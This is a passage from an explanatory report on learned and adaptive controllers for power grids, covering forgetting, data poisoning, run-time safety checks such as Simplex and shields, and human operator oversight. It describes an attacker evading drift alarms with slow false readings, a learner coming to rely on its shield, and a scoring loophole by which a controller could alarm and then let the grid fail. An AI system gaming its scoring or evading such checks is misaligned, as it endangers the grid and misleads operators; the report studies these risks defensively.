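The modelled system is stable with any positive gain k. The actual system is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. The adaptive controller did not limit its gain. In one simulation, the controller had a constant target and couldn't cancel a small, steady oscillation. The remaining error kept increasing the gain until the gain passed the limit and the system became unstable.

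Shen and colleagues give a standard condition for a simple update rule to be stable, and write that complex adaptive systems often violate it. Roughly, the error must lag a change by less than a quarter of a cycle at every frequency. A simple delayed response meets this condition. When the faster part is included, the lag reaches half a cycle at about 2.6 oscillations per second, so a correction at that frequency increases the error.

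Small parameter changes can therefore be unsafe. The gain in this example can drift upward for a long time while control appears normal. According to Lippi, later adaptive methods limit such drift with explicit bounds and filters that remove fast signals. A fixed upper limit on the gain would prevent this failure if engineers knew enough about the fast dynamics to set it below 17.

### Forgetting rare emergencies

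A neural network uses many of the same parameters in different situations, so an update for a mild afternoon also changes how it responds to an ice storm. A controller may update for six months without any winter weather, and its results may look good throughout because those months don't test the behaviour it has lost.

Lippi notes that learning from one measurement at a time encourages this kind of forgetting. The network follows current conditions closely and loses what it had learned about others. This does little harm in a repetitive task like the oscillator's, but it matters for machines that switch between modes.

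In *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection*, Aslami, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting in a detector of cyberattacks on frequency control. The attacks target smart inverters, which connect solar panels, batteries and similar equipment to the grid and can help steady its frequency. An attacker changes how an inverter responds to frequency deviations, and the detector must identify which of ten buses, if any, is under attack. The tests were five-second runs on a reduced model of the New England grid.

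The original detector was right 71.6% of the time on simple attacks. Aslami and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that cut its accuracy to 3.6%. Further training against the new attacker raised the detector's accuracy on those attacks to 56.6%, but its accuracy on the simple attacks fell to 23.6%. After four rounds of new attackers and further training, accuracy on the simple attacks was 13.6%, not much better than the 9% from guessing among 11 answers. Each new detector started with the previous one's parameters, but that wasn't enough to preserve what the previous one had learned.

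The detector was trained in separate rounds and doesn't control anything. A live grid controller might forget faster or more slowly, depending on how much its conditions change. The experiment still shows that a network can lose most of an ability after one round of training on something closely related.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old situations into the new training data. Aslami and colleagues trained a detector on all the earlier attackers, with the original attacks making up 80% of the mixture. Its accuracy was 75.4% on the original attacks and at least 98.8% on the others. Those high figures are partly due to the attackers repeating themselves, so that much of the test data had already appeared in training. Replay preserved old abilities but gave little protection against an unfamiliar attack. When the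 researchers trained another attacker against all the earlier detectors, the new detector's accuracy on it was only 21.7%.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) makes it costly to change the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Ezeakunne and colleagues use this loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · Σ_j F_j(θ_j − θ*_j)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the training data, θ*_j is the old value of parameter j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_j, from a quantity called the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the old results are to that parameter. Suppose a parameter's old value is 0 and its loss on the new data is (θ − 1)², so the new data alone would move it to 1. Minimizing the total loss gives

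θ = 1/(1 + λF)

With λ = 0.5, an important parameter with F = 10 moves only to 0.17, while an unimportant one with F = 0.1 moves to 0.95.

Ezeakunne and colleagues used both remedies when they adapted their network from the 12 old grids to the new 1,354-bus grid. Ordinary retraining used only data from the new grid. In the table, errors on the new grid are percentages of the range of true values, and changes on the old grids are average increases in percentage points. Active power does useful work, while reactive power helps to maintain voltage.

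| Prediction | New grid, before training | New grid, ordinary retraining | New grid, replay and EWC | Old grids, ordinary retraining | Old grids, replay and EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 12.98 | 1.44 | 1.90 | +12.00 | +0.26 |
| Voltage angle | 11.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 | +138.23 | +0.12 |
| Active power | 20.79 | 0.42 | 0.45 | +1,891.82 | +1.25 |
| Reactive power | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.17 | +103.79 | +1.54 |

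Ordinary retraining gave slightly better results on the new grid than retraining with both remedies, but it made the network useless on the old grids. An increase of 1,892 points means the typical error in active power was about 19 times the entire range of true values. With both remedies, the network kept most of its accuracy on the old grids. Errors there rose by less than 2 points on average, although reactive-power errors rose by 3.2 points on one small grid.

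These results are encouraging for grid software, but the network predicts power flows and doesn't choose actions. Ezeakunne and colleagues didn't test replay and EWC separately, so either one may have produced most of the benefit. They also had plenty of simulated data from every old grid, whereas a controller on a real grid may have only a handful of past emergencies to replay.

Replaying a random sample of old data and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can both fail to preserve what a controller has learned about rare emergencies. If severe storms occur on 1 day in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing none. EWC measures each parameter's importance, F, as an average over the old data. A parameter with F = 100 on storm days and 0 on all others has an average of 0.1, so it can move almost all the way to its new value. Engineers can correct for this by storing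 every emergency and giving those examples extra weight, as long as they know which situations count as emergencies.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In a 2024 study that Lippi cites, Dohare and colleagues found this in standard deep networks trained on long sequences of tasks.

One possible cause is saturation of the hidden units. Each hidden unit in Lippi's network outputs tanh(z), which flattens out near 1 or −1 when the input z is large in magnitude. Updates to the parameters that feed the unit are proportional to the slope, 1 − tanh²(z). The slope is 1 at z = 0 but only 0.00018 at z = 5, so the same error produces an update about 5,500 times smaller. If thousands of updates have pushed many units into the flat region, the network may barely adapt when a new power line changes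 the flows.

A controller that has lost the ability to learn can be mistaken for one that has learned successfully. Its updates are small, which usually means that little is left to correct, and its results may stay good until conditions change. Engineers can test a copy on an artificial change, such as a simulated new line, and check how quickly it adapts. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. This is risky in a live controller, because a unit that seldom matters in ordinary conditions may matter in an emergency.

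### Poisoned data

*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a system learns. False measurements can mislead any controller, but a fixed policy recovers once they no longer affect its input. A controller that learns during operation may store the error in its parameters and continue to act on it after the attack has ended.

In an illustrative case, a controller estimates how much a line's load falls when it cuts a certain generator's output by 100 megawatts. The true figure is 30 megawatts. After each cut, the controller moves its estimate 1% of the way towards the latest measurement. An attacker falsifies the measurements so that the load appears to fall by 50 megawatts. After 100 observations, the estimate is 42.7 megawatts. The attack then stops, and the line is 40 megawatts over its limit. The controller cuts generation by 94 megawatts, which would be enough if its estimate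 were right, but the line's load falls by only 28 megawatts and the overload continues. After 100 more observations, all accurate, the estimate is still 34.6 megawatts.

An alarm for sudden changes might catch this attack, but the attacker could avoid it by raising the false readings 0.2 megawatts at a time. A real change in the grid, the kind that live learning is meant to adapt to, can produce the same gradual pattern, so a drift alarm alone can't distinguish the two. Independent measurements can help, because the power entering a substation must match the power leaving it, apart from small losses. If an attacker controls only one sensor, the false readings will usually not balance with the others.

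A faulty sensor can do the same damage without an attacker. At ERCOT, wrong input data could go unnoticed for more than six months, which suggests how long a controller that learns in operation might train on errors. To repair the controller, engineers need a copy of its parameters saved before the first false measurement. If they can't tell when that was, they have to go back to the last version they trust and discard everything the controller has learned since, including anything correct about the changing grid.

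## Limiting a controller's actions at run time

Forgotten skills, drifting parameters and poisoned data harm a live grid only through the controller's actions. Engineers can therefore put a separate check between the controller and the grid, and this check needs no information about how the controller learned or when its parameters last changed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such checks for many kinds of machine, including some with a human at the controls. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

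### Switching while the fallback can still cope

The *Simplex* design pairs a complex controller with a simpler, trusted fallback controller. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to introduce new control software while the system is running. With a learned controller, it works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
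2. A decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system within its limits from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
5. The learned controller regains control once the system is far enough from danger.

Step 3 requires the state to be *recoverable*, meaning that the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Being within the limits now isn't enough. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but nobody could stop it in time.

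Suppose a line's loading rises by 2 points every five minutes, and the fallback controller's cut in generation takes ten minutes to have any effect. Loading will rise another 4 points after the fallback takes over, so the highest recoverable loading is 96%. At 94%, the next step leads to 96%, and the learned controller may continue. At 96%, the next step would lead to 98%, so the fallback takes over and the loading peaks at 100%. An alarm set at 100% would come ten minutes too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one step and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region. In this example, the fallback would take over above 94%.

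Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or they can simulate the fallback controller at every step to check whether it would still succeed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, calculating the states in advance can become intractable for complex systems, while simulation becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives in advance the conditions for switching to a fallback controller in a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage at a solar installation. The fallback is a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage in proportion to the power flow. The switching conditions use a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state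 and can't fall from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. At run time, the decision module predicts h one control period ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, it switches to the fallback.

For example, if h is 0.5 and falls by 4 per second, its predicted value 0.1 seconds ahead is 0.1. The network stays in control if the maximum error is 0.05, but the fallback takes over if it is 0.15. The module also switches to the fallback if any variable could cross its operating limit within one period.

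Damare and colleagues report that their design kept the simulated microgrid safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller, and that it didn't switch to the fallback too readily. The design can also retrain the network while the fallback is in control. This is a form of live learning, since the network resumes control with new parameters that nobody has approved.

These guarantees hold only if the fallback controller is safe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers assume this, and also assume that switching works correctly. Proofs also tend to underestimate the region from which the fallback can recover, which leads to needless switches. When the learned controller tries to leave the known region, the paper's system hands control to the fallback and then tries to prove that the fallback could have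 recovered from the state ahead. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state to the region and won't intervene there again. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe, so the fallback can itself be a neural network.

Control can also switch back and forth between the two controllers. Engineers call this *chatter*, and it wears out equipment. A latch prevents this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. Damare and colleagues return control only if h is likely to stay positive for several more periods. For example, if h fell by 4 per second, it would have to start at 2 or more to last five periods of 0.1 seconds.

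### Rejecting single actions

Unlike Simplex, a shield leaves the learned controller in control after blocking an action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) distinguishes two types of shield. A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the controller's chosen action if it is unsafe.

Preemptive and post-posed shields can produce different actions. Suppose a grid controller's first choice is to split a substation, its second is to change generation, and its third is to do nothing, and only the split is unsafe. With a preemptive shield, the controller changes generation. A post-posed shield that always substitutes "do nothing" would leave the problem unsolved.

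Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "never reopen a switch within 15 minutes of closing it". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build a shield automatically from such rules and an approximate model of the system. In its experiments, learners with shields did at least as well as learners without them, and usually better.

### Finding the nearest permitted action

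A safety filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible. *FAITH* (2026) gives the standard optimization problem, which in the present notation is

minimize ‖a − a_proposed‖² over all available actions a

subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

Here h is a safety margin that is negative outside the limits, and h(next) is its predicted value after action a. The constraint is the discrete barrier condition. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the margin the controller may use up in one step. It is unrelated to the discount factor in training. If the margin is positive now, the condition keeps it positive at the next step.

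A line at 95% of its limit has a margin of 5 points. With γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so loading may rise to 96%, then to 96.8%, then to 97.4%, and to only 99.5% by the tenth step. The controller could go from 95% to 100% in one step if γ were 1, and could never reduce the margin if γ were 0. If the line is already at 105%, the margin is −5, and γ = 0.2 requires the loading to fall to 104% or less.

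Suppose the controller proposes raising the output of two generators by 40 megawatts each while the line is at 95% loading. Each megawatt from the first adds 0.05 points to the line's loading, and each megawatt from the second adds 0.01. These figures include the effect of cuts elsewhere to keep supply and demand equal. The proposal would add 2.4 points, but the filter permits only 1. The nearest permitted action raises the first generator by about 13 megawatts and the second by about 35. The filter reduces the first generator's increase more because that generator has more effect on the line. At 80% loading, the filter would let the margin fall by 4 points, so the original proposal would pass unchanged.

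*FAITH* also notes that the smallest change isn't necessarily the best one for the task. The filter would make the same cut if the first generator were a wind farm with free power and the second burned expensive gas. The calculation is simplest for actions that vary smoothly, such as changes in generation. A switch is either open or closed, so the filter has to compare separate options, and "nearest" might mean the fewest changes to the proposed switching.

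Hobbs and colleagues prefer filters to Simplex where smooth control matters, because a filter brakes gradually instead of handing over control abruptly. By contrast, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a fault of filters and favours Simplex for small computers. Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Many filters use equations for continuous time but run in steps. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that such a filter can be inactive at one step and let through an action whose effects it can't correct at the next. The discrete condition above avoids this problem but is usually harder to solve in real time.

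### A shielding experiment on simulated grids

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik tests a shield in Grid2Op that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. Malik compares an ordinary flat policy, trained with PPO, with a hierarchical one that chooses more abstract goals. Malik trained the policies on a grid with 14 substations, then tested them on that grid in normal conditions (30 runs), on the same grid with a forced line outage (20 runs), and on a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining. In the table, a full run is 200 steps, and peak loading is the average of each run's highest value.

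| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flat | 164 | 92% | Not given |
| Normal | Flat, with shield | 188 | 89% | Not given |
| Normal | Random actions, with shield | 102 | 96% | Not given |
| Line outage | Flat | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Line outage | Flat, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
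| Larger grid | Flat | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Larger grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's average survival time, but peak loading still averaged 114%, well above the shield's limit. An outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and rejecting a bad action doesn't relieve the line. Even with a shield, the random controller failed sooner than the flat policy did without one.

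Malik concludes that reliable control needs both the hierarchy and the shield, but the figures don't establish this. After an outage, the shield rejected only five of the hierarchical policy's actions across all 20 runs, an average of 0.25 per run. It rejected nothing in at least 15 of those runs, so removing it would not have changed them. Malik didn't report results for the hierarchical policy without a shield in this test. On the larger grid, removing the shield raised the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 87% to 98%, but every controller survived to the end, and the flat policy without a shield did almost as well as the full system.

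The description of the shield is also inconsistent. In the main text, the shield has a limit of 100% and replaces a rejected action with the nearest safe one, but in the appendix the limit is 98% and the shield replaces a rejected action with no action. According to the appendix, the controllers could only do nothing or disconnect a single line. The preprint also contains an instruction to replace its placeholder figures. It offers preliminary evidence that a shield can help a fixed policy, but no direct evidence about live learning, because every policy's parameters stayed fixed during the tests.

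### Does a run-time limit make live learning safe?

The case for combining a live learner with a run-time check depends on the check being independent of the learner. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers don't have to verify the check again when the primary controller changes. This would partly make up for the learner's lack of a test record, since the check stays the same and its own record keeps growing. But they add that a run-time check isn't a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

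The shield's record also depends on which actions the controller has proposed. Suppose a controller proposed one unsafe action a month for ten years and the shield stopped all 120. By the rule of three, the shield could still miss up to 1 in 40 unsafe actions of that kind. A controller that learns during operation might, if its learning goes wrong, propose hundreds of unsafe actions in a day, including kinds the shield has never encountered.

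#### Wrong models and wrong measurements

A shield's predictions come from a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from it. The original Simplex design, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), protects only against faults in the complex controller. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so a Simplex design for the intact system may not work for the damaged one. On a grid, the check is therefore least reliable just after an outage, when a learned controller is also more likely to meet unfamiliar conditions.

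A low γ makes up for some errors. In the generator example, the filter lets the controller use a fifth of the margin per step, so the line would stay below its limit even if each megawatt had four times the expected effect. But if the line is at 99.5% and demand unexpectedly adds 1 percentage point, the line exceeds its limit whatever γ is.

Engineers can respond with a robust margin. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conditions strict enough to hold despite disturbances and model errors up to a known size. If predictions of loading can be wrong by up to d points, a simple version is

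h(predicted) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now) + d

With γ = 0.2 and d = 1, a line at 95% needs a predicted margin of at least 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 points, so the controller may not plan any further increase. Allowing for an error of 1 point therefore makes 5% of the line's capacity unavailable in steady operation. With γ = 1, only 1% would be unavailable, but the controller could then plan to go from 95% to 99% in one step. With either value of γ, the guarantee fails if the true error is 2 points instead of the assumed 1.

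Even with a perfect model, a filter can allow unsafe actions if its measurements are wrong. Suppose a line is at 97% but its meter reads 92%. The filter calculates a margin of 8 points and lets loading rise by 1.6 points. If the controller uses the full increase allowed at each step, the line passes 100% on the third step, while the meter still reads about 96%. Hobbs and colleagues recommend separate monitors for missing signals and implausible values. Without them, a collision-avoidance system with a failed navigation sensor could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

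#### No permitted action, or no time to find one

Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. If rising demand is about to take the line from 95% to 97%, the filter must offset 1 point, which means cutting the first generator by 20 megawatts. If that generator can change by only 10 megawatts per step and nothing else can help, no action meets the condition, so the optimization problem has no solution. *FAITH* points out that the problem then doesn't identify the least harmful action. Engineers have to specify a fallback in advance, such as choosing the action with the smallest predicted overload.

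Ideally, the filter would act early enough to keep the system out of such a state. The function h is a *control barrier function* only if every state within the limits has an available action that meets the condition. The spare capacity of a line often fails this test, because loading can rise faster than generators can respond. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls constructing a valid function a well-known difficulty. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), valid functions also tend to be conservative, generally guaranteeing safety only within a region smaller than the largest possible one.

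The check must also finish before the controller has to act. Suppose a shield compares 55 ways to reconfigure a substation and tests each with all lines in service and with each of 59 lines out in turn. That requires 3,300 power-flow calculations. At a tenth of a second each on one processor, they take five and a half minutes, longer than a five-minute control step. Parallel computing could make this practical, but primary frequency response leaves time only for much simpler checks.

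*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repeated optimization with a direct formula, which helps at very high control rates. Other designs switch to a stored safe plan if the calculation does not finish in time. On a power grid, a stored plan may become unsafe as demand changes, so the software needs to keep checking it.

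#### Slow harm

Checking each action separately can allow a series of actions that leads to a bad result. For example, if a switch lasts for 2,000 operations and a controller uses it ten times a day, the switch wears out in 200 days even though each operation is safe. The controller could also keep a line at 99% of its limit for months, which would probably breach the N-1 criterion.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) distinguishes limits at each moment from limits on a total over time, and suggests the second kind for battery wear, carbon emissions and equipment heating. A shield can limit such harm if engineers keep a running total. The shield might allow the switch 50 operations a month, or include the N-1 criterion in every check. This works only for harm that somebody has thought to measure. Overly strict limits also cause problems, because a controller that uses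 up its 50 operations by the 20th has none left for a storm on the 25th.

Forgetting is another slow problem that a shield can hide. If a live learner has forgotten how to handle ice storms, the shield may keep blocking its bad proposals. The grid then depends on the replacement actions or the fallback controller, which may be much less capable than the learner once was.

#### Relying on the correction

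A learner can come to depend on the shield if its training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. Suppose it proposes to raise a generator's output by 40 megawatts, the shield cuts this to 20, and the result earns a reward of 1. If the learning method credits that reward to the original proposal, proposing 40 earns as much as proposing 20. Training then does not steer the learner away from 40, and if the shield fails or engineers loosen it, the full 40-megawatt increase will go through.

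A penalty for each correction removes the tie. If the learner loses 0.01 for every megawatt the filter changes, proposing 40 megawatts earns 0.8 and proposing 20 earns 1. Too large a penalty would make the learner too cautious near the limit, and a faulty filter would teach it to avoid good actions. The good results in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* don't rule out dependence on the shield, because those learners had their shields in place. Engineers can test for this dependence by running a copy of the policy in a simulator with the shield turned off.

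They can also watch how often the shield intervenes. In Malik's outage test, it rejected about 15% of the flat policy's actions, and in Shamseldein's frequency study, the safety stack rejected almost every action once inertia changed. A sudden rise in rejections is a good reason to stop learning and return to an earlier version. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the shield also allows dangerous actions that its model wrongly predicts are safe.

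This makes it risky to let the shield learn from the same live data as the controller. In the earlier poisoning example, a shield trained on the same false readings would have allowed the inadequate cut in generation. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the shield's model separate and fixed, and by requiring that every change to it pass its own release gate.

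## What human operators can check and teach

A shield can check only what engineers have put into its model. An operator may know that a repair crew is working at a substation, or that power station staff have just phoned to report a leaking valve, even if no measurement shows either. Operators can use this knowledge to approve or veto actions, to step in when the controller signals that it needs help, and to give corrections that the controller learns from. The entries in the table below are judgements based on the evidence in the rest of this section.

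| Job | Information the operator needs | Time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | The proposal, its predicted results and the alternatives | A full review of every action | Approval becomes a habit |
| Watching with a veto | An up-to-date picture of the grid and notice of the next action | Constant attention, plus enough time to stop the action | Attention fades, and the veto comes too late |
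| Answering requests for help | The place, the likely deadline and what the controller has tried | Perhaps half an hour per request | Requests come too late, too often or for the wrong place |
| Correcting the controller | The situation, the controller's action and, ideally, its outcome | Up to a full review per correction | The controller learns from wrong or missing corrections |

### Approving every action

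An operator who spends 3 minutes reviewing each of 60 recommendations in an eight-hour shift needs 3 hours, over a third of the shift, and also has to handle phone calls, switching and alarms. Recommendations also tend to arrive together. If 25 come in one stormy hour, they take 75 minutes to review, so some decisions will be late even if the operator would have had enough time for any one of them alone.

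If an operator reviews 60 recommendations per shift and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one appears about every 17 shifts. Cutting each review from 3 minutes to 10 seconds saves almost three hours per shift and does no harm on most days, so approval can become a habit. *Automation bias* is the more general tendency to follow an automatic system even when other information contradicts it. Mussi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an operator in a grid emergency who trusts the software's recommendations too much and neglects the manual actions needed to relieve a congested line.

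If 1 in 1,000 recommended actions is wrong, careful reviews that catch 90% of the errors reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. Habitual approval that catches only 20% reduces it to 1 in 1,250, which is hardly better than no approval. The log looks almost the same either way, because it shows a person's approval next to nearly every action. Engineers can look for the difference by recording how long reviews take and by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions.

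Operators can easily get into the habit of accepting recommendations by reflex when a screen shows only one, with an "accept" button. GridOptions instead shows them a range of options, with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission company. For instance, such a tool might show that splitting a substation relieves the overloaded line at almost no cost but breaches the N-1 criterion elsewhere, while redispatch costs €8,000 and breaches nothing. The operator then has to compare the two before choosing.

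Comparing options takes longer than checking one, though. At five minutes each, 60 decisions would take five hours. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this design to make operators less likely to rely on the software too much or too little, which is plausible. However, Mussi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, concede there is little evidence on how more transparent software affects operators' response times, workload or awareness of the situation.

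### Watching with a veto

A veto takes less of the operator's time because actions go ahead unless the operator objects. But it depends on sustained attention, which people are bad at when nothing happens. Mussi and colleagues write that people in a passive supervisory role quickly become less vigilant and more tired, and that they lose skills they don't use. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) call the result the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which operators stop following events and, when they suddenly have to intervene, don't know what the problem is or where it started.

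Suppose a controller announces each action five minutes in advance. An operator who has followed the evening's events needs two minutes to see that an action is wrong, and can veto it in time. An operator who hasn't been following must first find out which lines are out of service and what the controller has done in the past hour. If that takes six minutes, and judging the action takes another two, the veto comes three minutes after the action. Engineers should therefore measure how long takeovers take with operators who have spent hours watching a quiet grid, since operators at the start of a drill are already alert.

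For *Being in Control*, a thesis on control-room work, Svensson (2025) interviewed 18 people from the Nordic power industry and from research. Several feared that automation would turn operators into passive observers who have to take over in the worst conditions. One pointed out that operators currently get much of their training by running the system. If software makes most of the decisions, companies will have to replace that practice with deliberate training. Svensson connects this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that people who must run a plant when its automation fails may have little recent experience of running it.

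Mussi and colleagues suggest making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI agents, which then divide up the work. The operator might tell the software to reduce the load in one region by 20% and let it choose the generators and switches. This would keep the operator involved in every major decision, but it might not preserve the skill of choosing the switches, which the operator would need if the software failed. Mussi and colleagues argue for the idea from research on human factors but don't test it.

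### What fifteen grid operators reported

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed Nordic grid operators and got 15 responses. Svensson's thesis gives detailed results for what appears to be the same survey. The table below converts the thesis's percentages into numbers of people.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
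|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated tools will become more common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My present tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my present tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Most of these operators were optimistic about future tools, even though most were dissatisfied with their current ones. They complained that they had too many tools, that some systems were very old, and that new ones arrived with bugs and without a proper introduction. One operator wondered whether staff would stay practiced in the manual fallback procedures or forget how to work without automation. Another wrote that with more automation, operators mainly learn how to fix bugs and how the algorithms work, and doubted that they want those skills. A third wanted to trust the process and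 stop double-checking so many numbers, which is understandable but would remove a check on the system.

Fifteen people are too few for precise conclusions. Even in a random sample, 9 optimists out of 15 would be compatible with anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths of all operators being optimistic. This sample wasn't random, because contacts at the grid companies passed the survey on and nobody knows how many operators received it. The survey asked for opinions and didn't measure how well anyone supervised a controller. Much of the automation the operators described was software for balancing supply and demand, and they might view a learned controller differently.

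One respondent complained that the control system gives many alarms the same priority, so operators can't tell which ones need a response. A controller that requests operator help adds to these alarms, so it needs to limit its requests.

### A controller that has to ask for help

The 2021 edition of the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competition tested whether a controller can detect that it is about to fail. Marot and colleagues report that it attracted about 100 participants. Their controllers ran about a third of a standard 118-bus grid through 24 test weeks in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. At any step, a controller could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid.

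An alarm was valid if the controller sent it 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator can't study the problem in less than 10 minutes, and that a warning more than an hour ahead isn't selective enough.

The controller also had an *attention budget*, which represents how much attention the operator has left to give. The budget α changes at each step t:

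α_{t+1} = α_t − 1 if the controller sends an alarm

α_{t+1} = α_t + 1.5/288 if it doesn't

The budget can't exceed 3, and the controller needs at least 1 to send an alarm. There are 288 steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. A controller with a full budget can send three alarms in a row, but then has to wait 16 hours before sending another.

Each test week received an alarm score:

- 100 points if there was no blackout
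- up to 100 points if there was a blackout after a valid alarm
- −200 points if there was a blackout without a valid alarm

For a valid alarm sent m minutes before the blackout, Marot and colleagues give the formula

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m|/25) × F

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 25 minutes ahead for the right area would score 60. If a controller sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and a score based on operating costs made up the other 70%.

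| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if it found none that would relieve an overload. The runner-up relied more on rules that responded to overloads as they appeared, together with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. It used up its alarm budget more often. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The winner got through that evening and failed near the end of the week, 20 minutes after a valid alarm.

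Both controllers were poor at locating the problem. The weekly scores don't fit the published formula, but all nine scores for valid alarms fit a version that squares |35 − m|/25 and sets F to two-thirds for the wrong area. For example, two alarms sent 45 minutes ahead each scored 56, where the published formula would give 60 or 40. If the squared version is right, only one of the nine alarms gave the right area.

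Most alarms were also not followed by a blackout. The winner sent roughly 80 alarms over about 130 simulated days, or 0.63 a day, and had only eight blackouts. An operator who spent 35 minutes on each alarm would need only about 22 minutes a day, so the workload is manageable. The harder problem is that operators may stop taking alarms seriously when so few precede a blackout.

No human took part in the tests, so after an alarm the controller carried on alone until it failed or the week ended. The competition therefore shows how well controllers can predict their own failures under a limit on alarms, but not whether operators would have prevented the blackouts. The scoring also gave a blackout after a perfect alarm the same 100 points as no blackout. A controller could in principle have raised an alarm and then deliberately let the grid fail, although the operating score discouraged this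 and Marot and colleagues saw no sign of it.

A further experiment tested a simple alarm rule with two controllers, neither of which finished any of the 24 test runs. The rule sent an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid alarm in 14 runs with a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 with an expert controller that tried to solve problems. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of the lines most open to attack, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

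The expert controller often fixed the overloads that had triggered an alarm, so the alarm wasted part of the budget. The controller's failures also had more complicated causes. If this pattern holds for other controllers, a more capable one will need less help, but predicting when it needs help will be harder. Some failures leave no time for a warning because the grid collapses soon after losing an important line.

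### Corrections as training data

An operator's corrections can also become training data. In Tu and colleagues' study, experts corrected the scores used in training, but an operator can show the controller directly which action to take.

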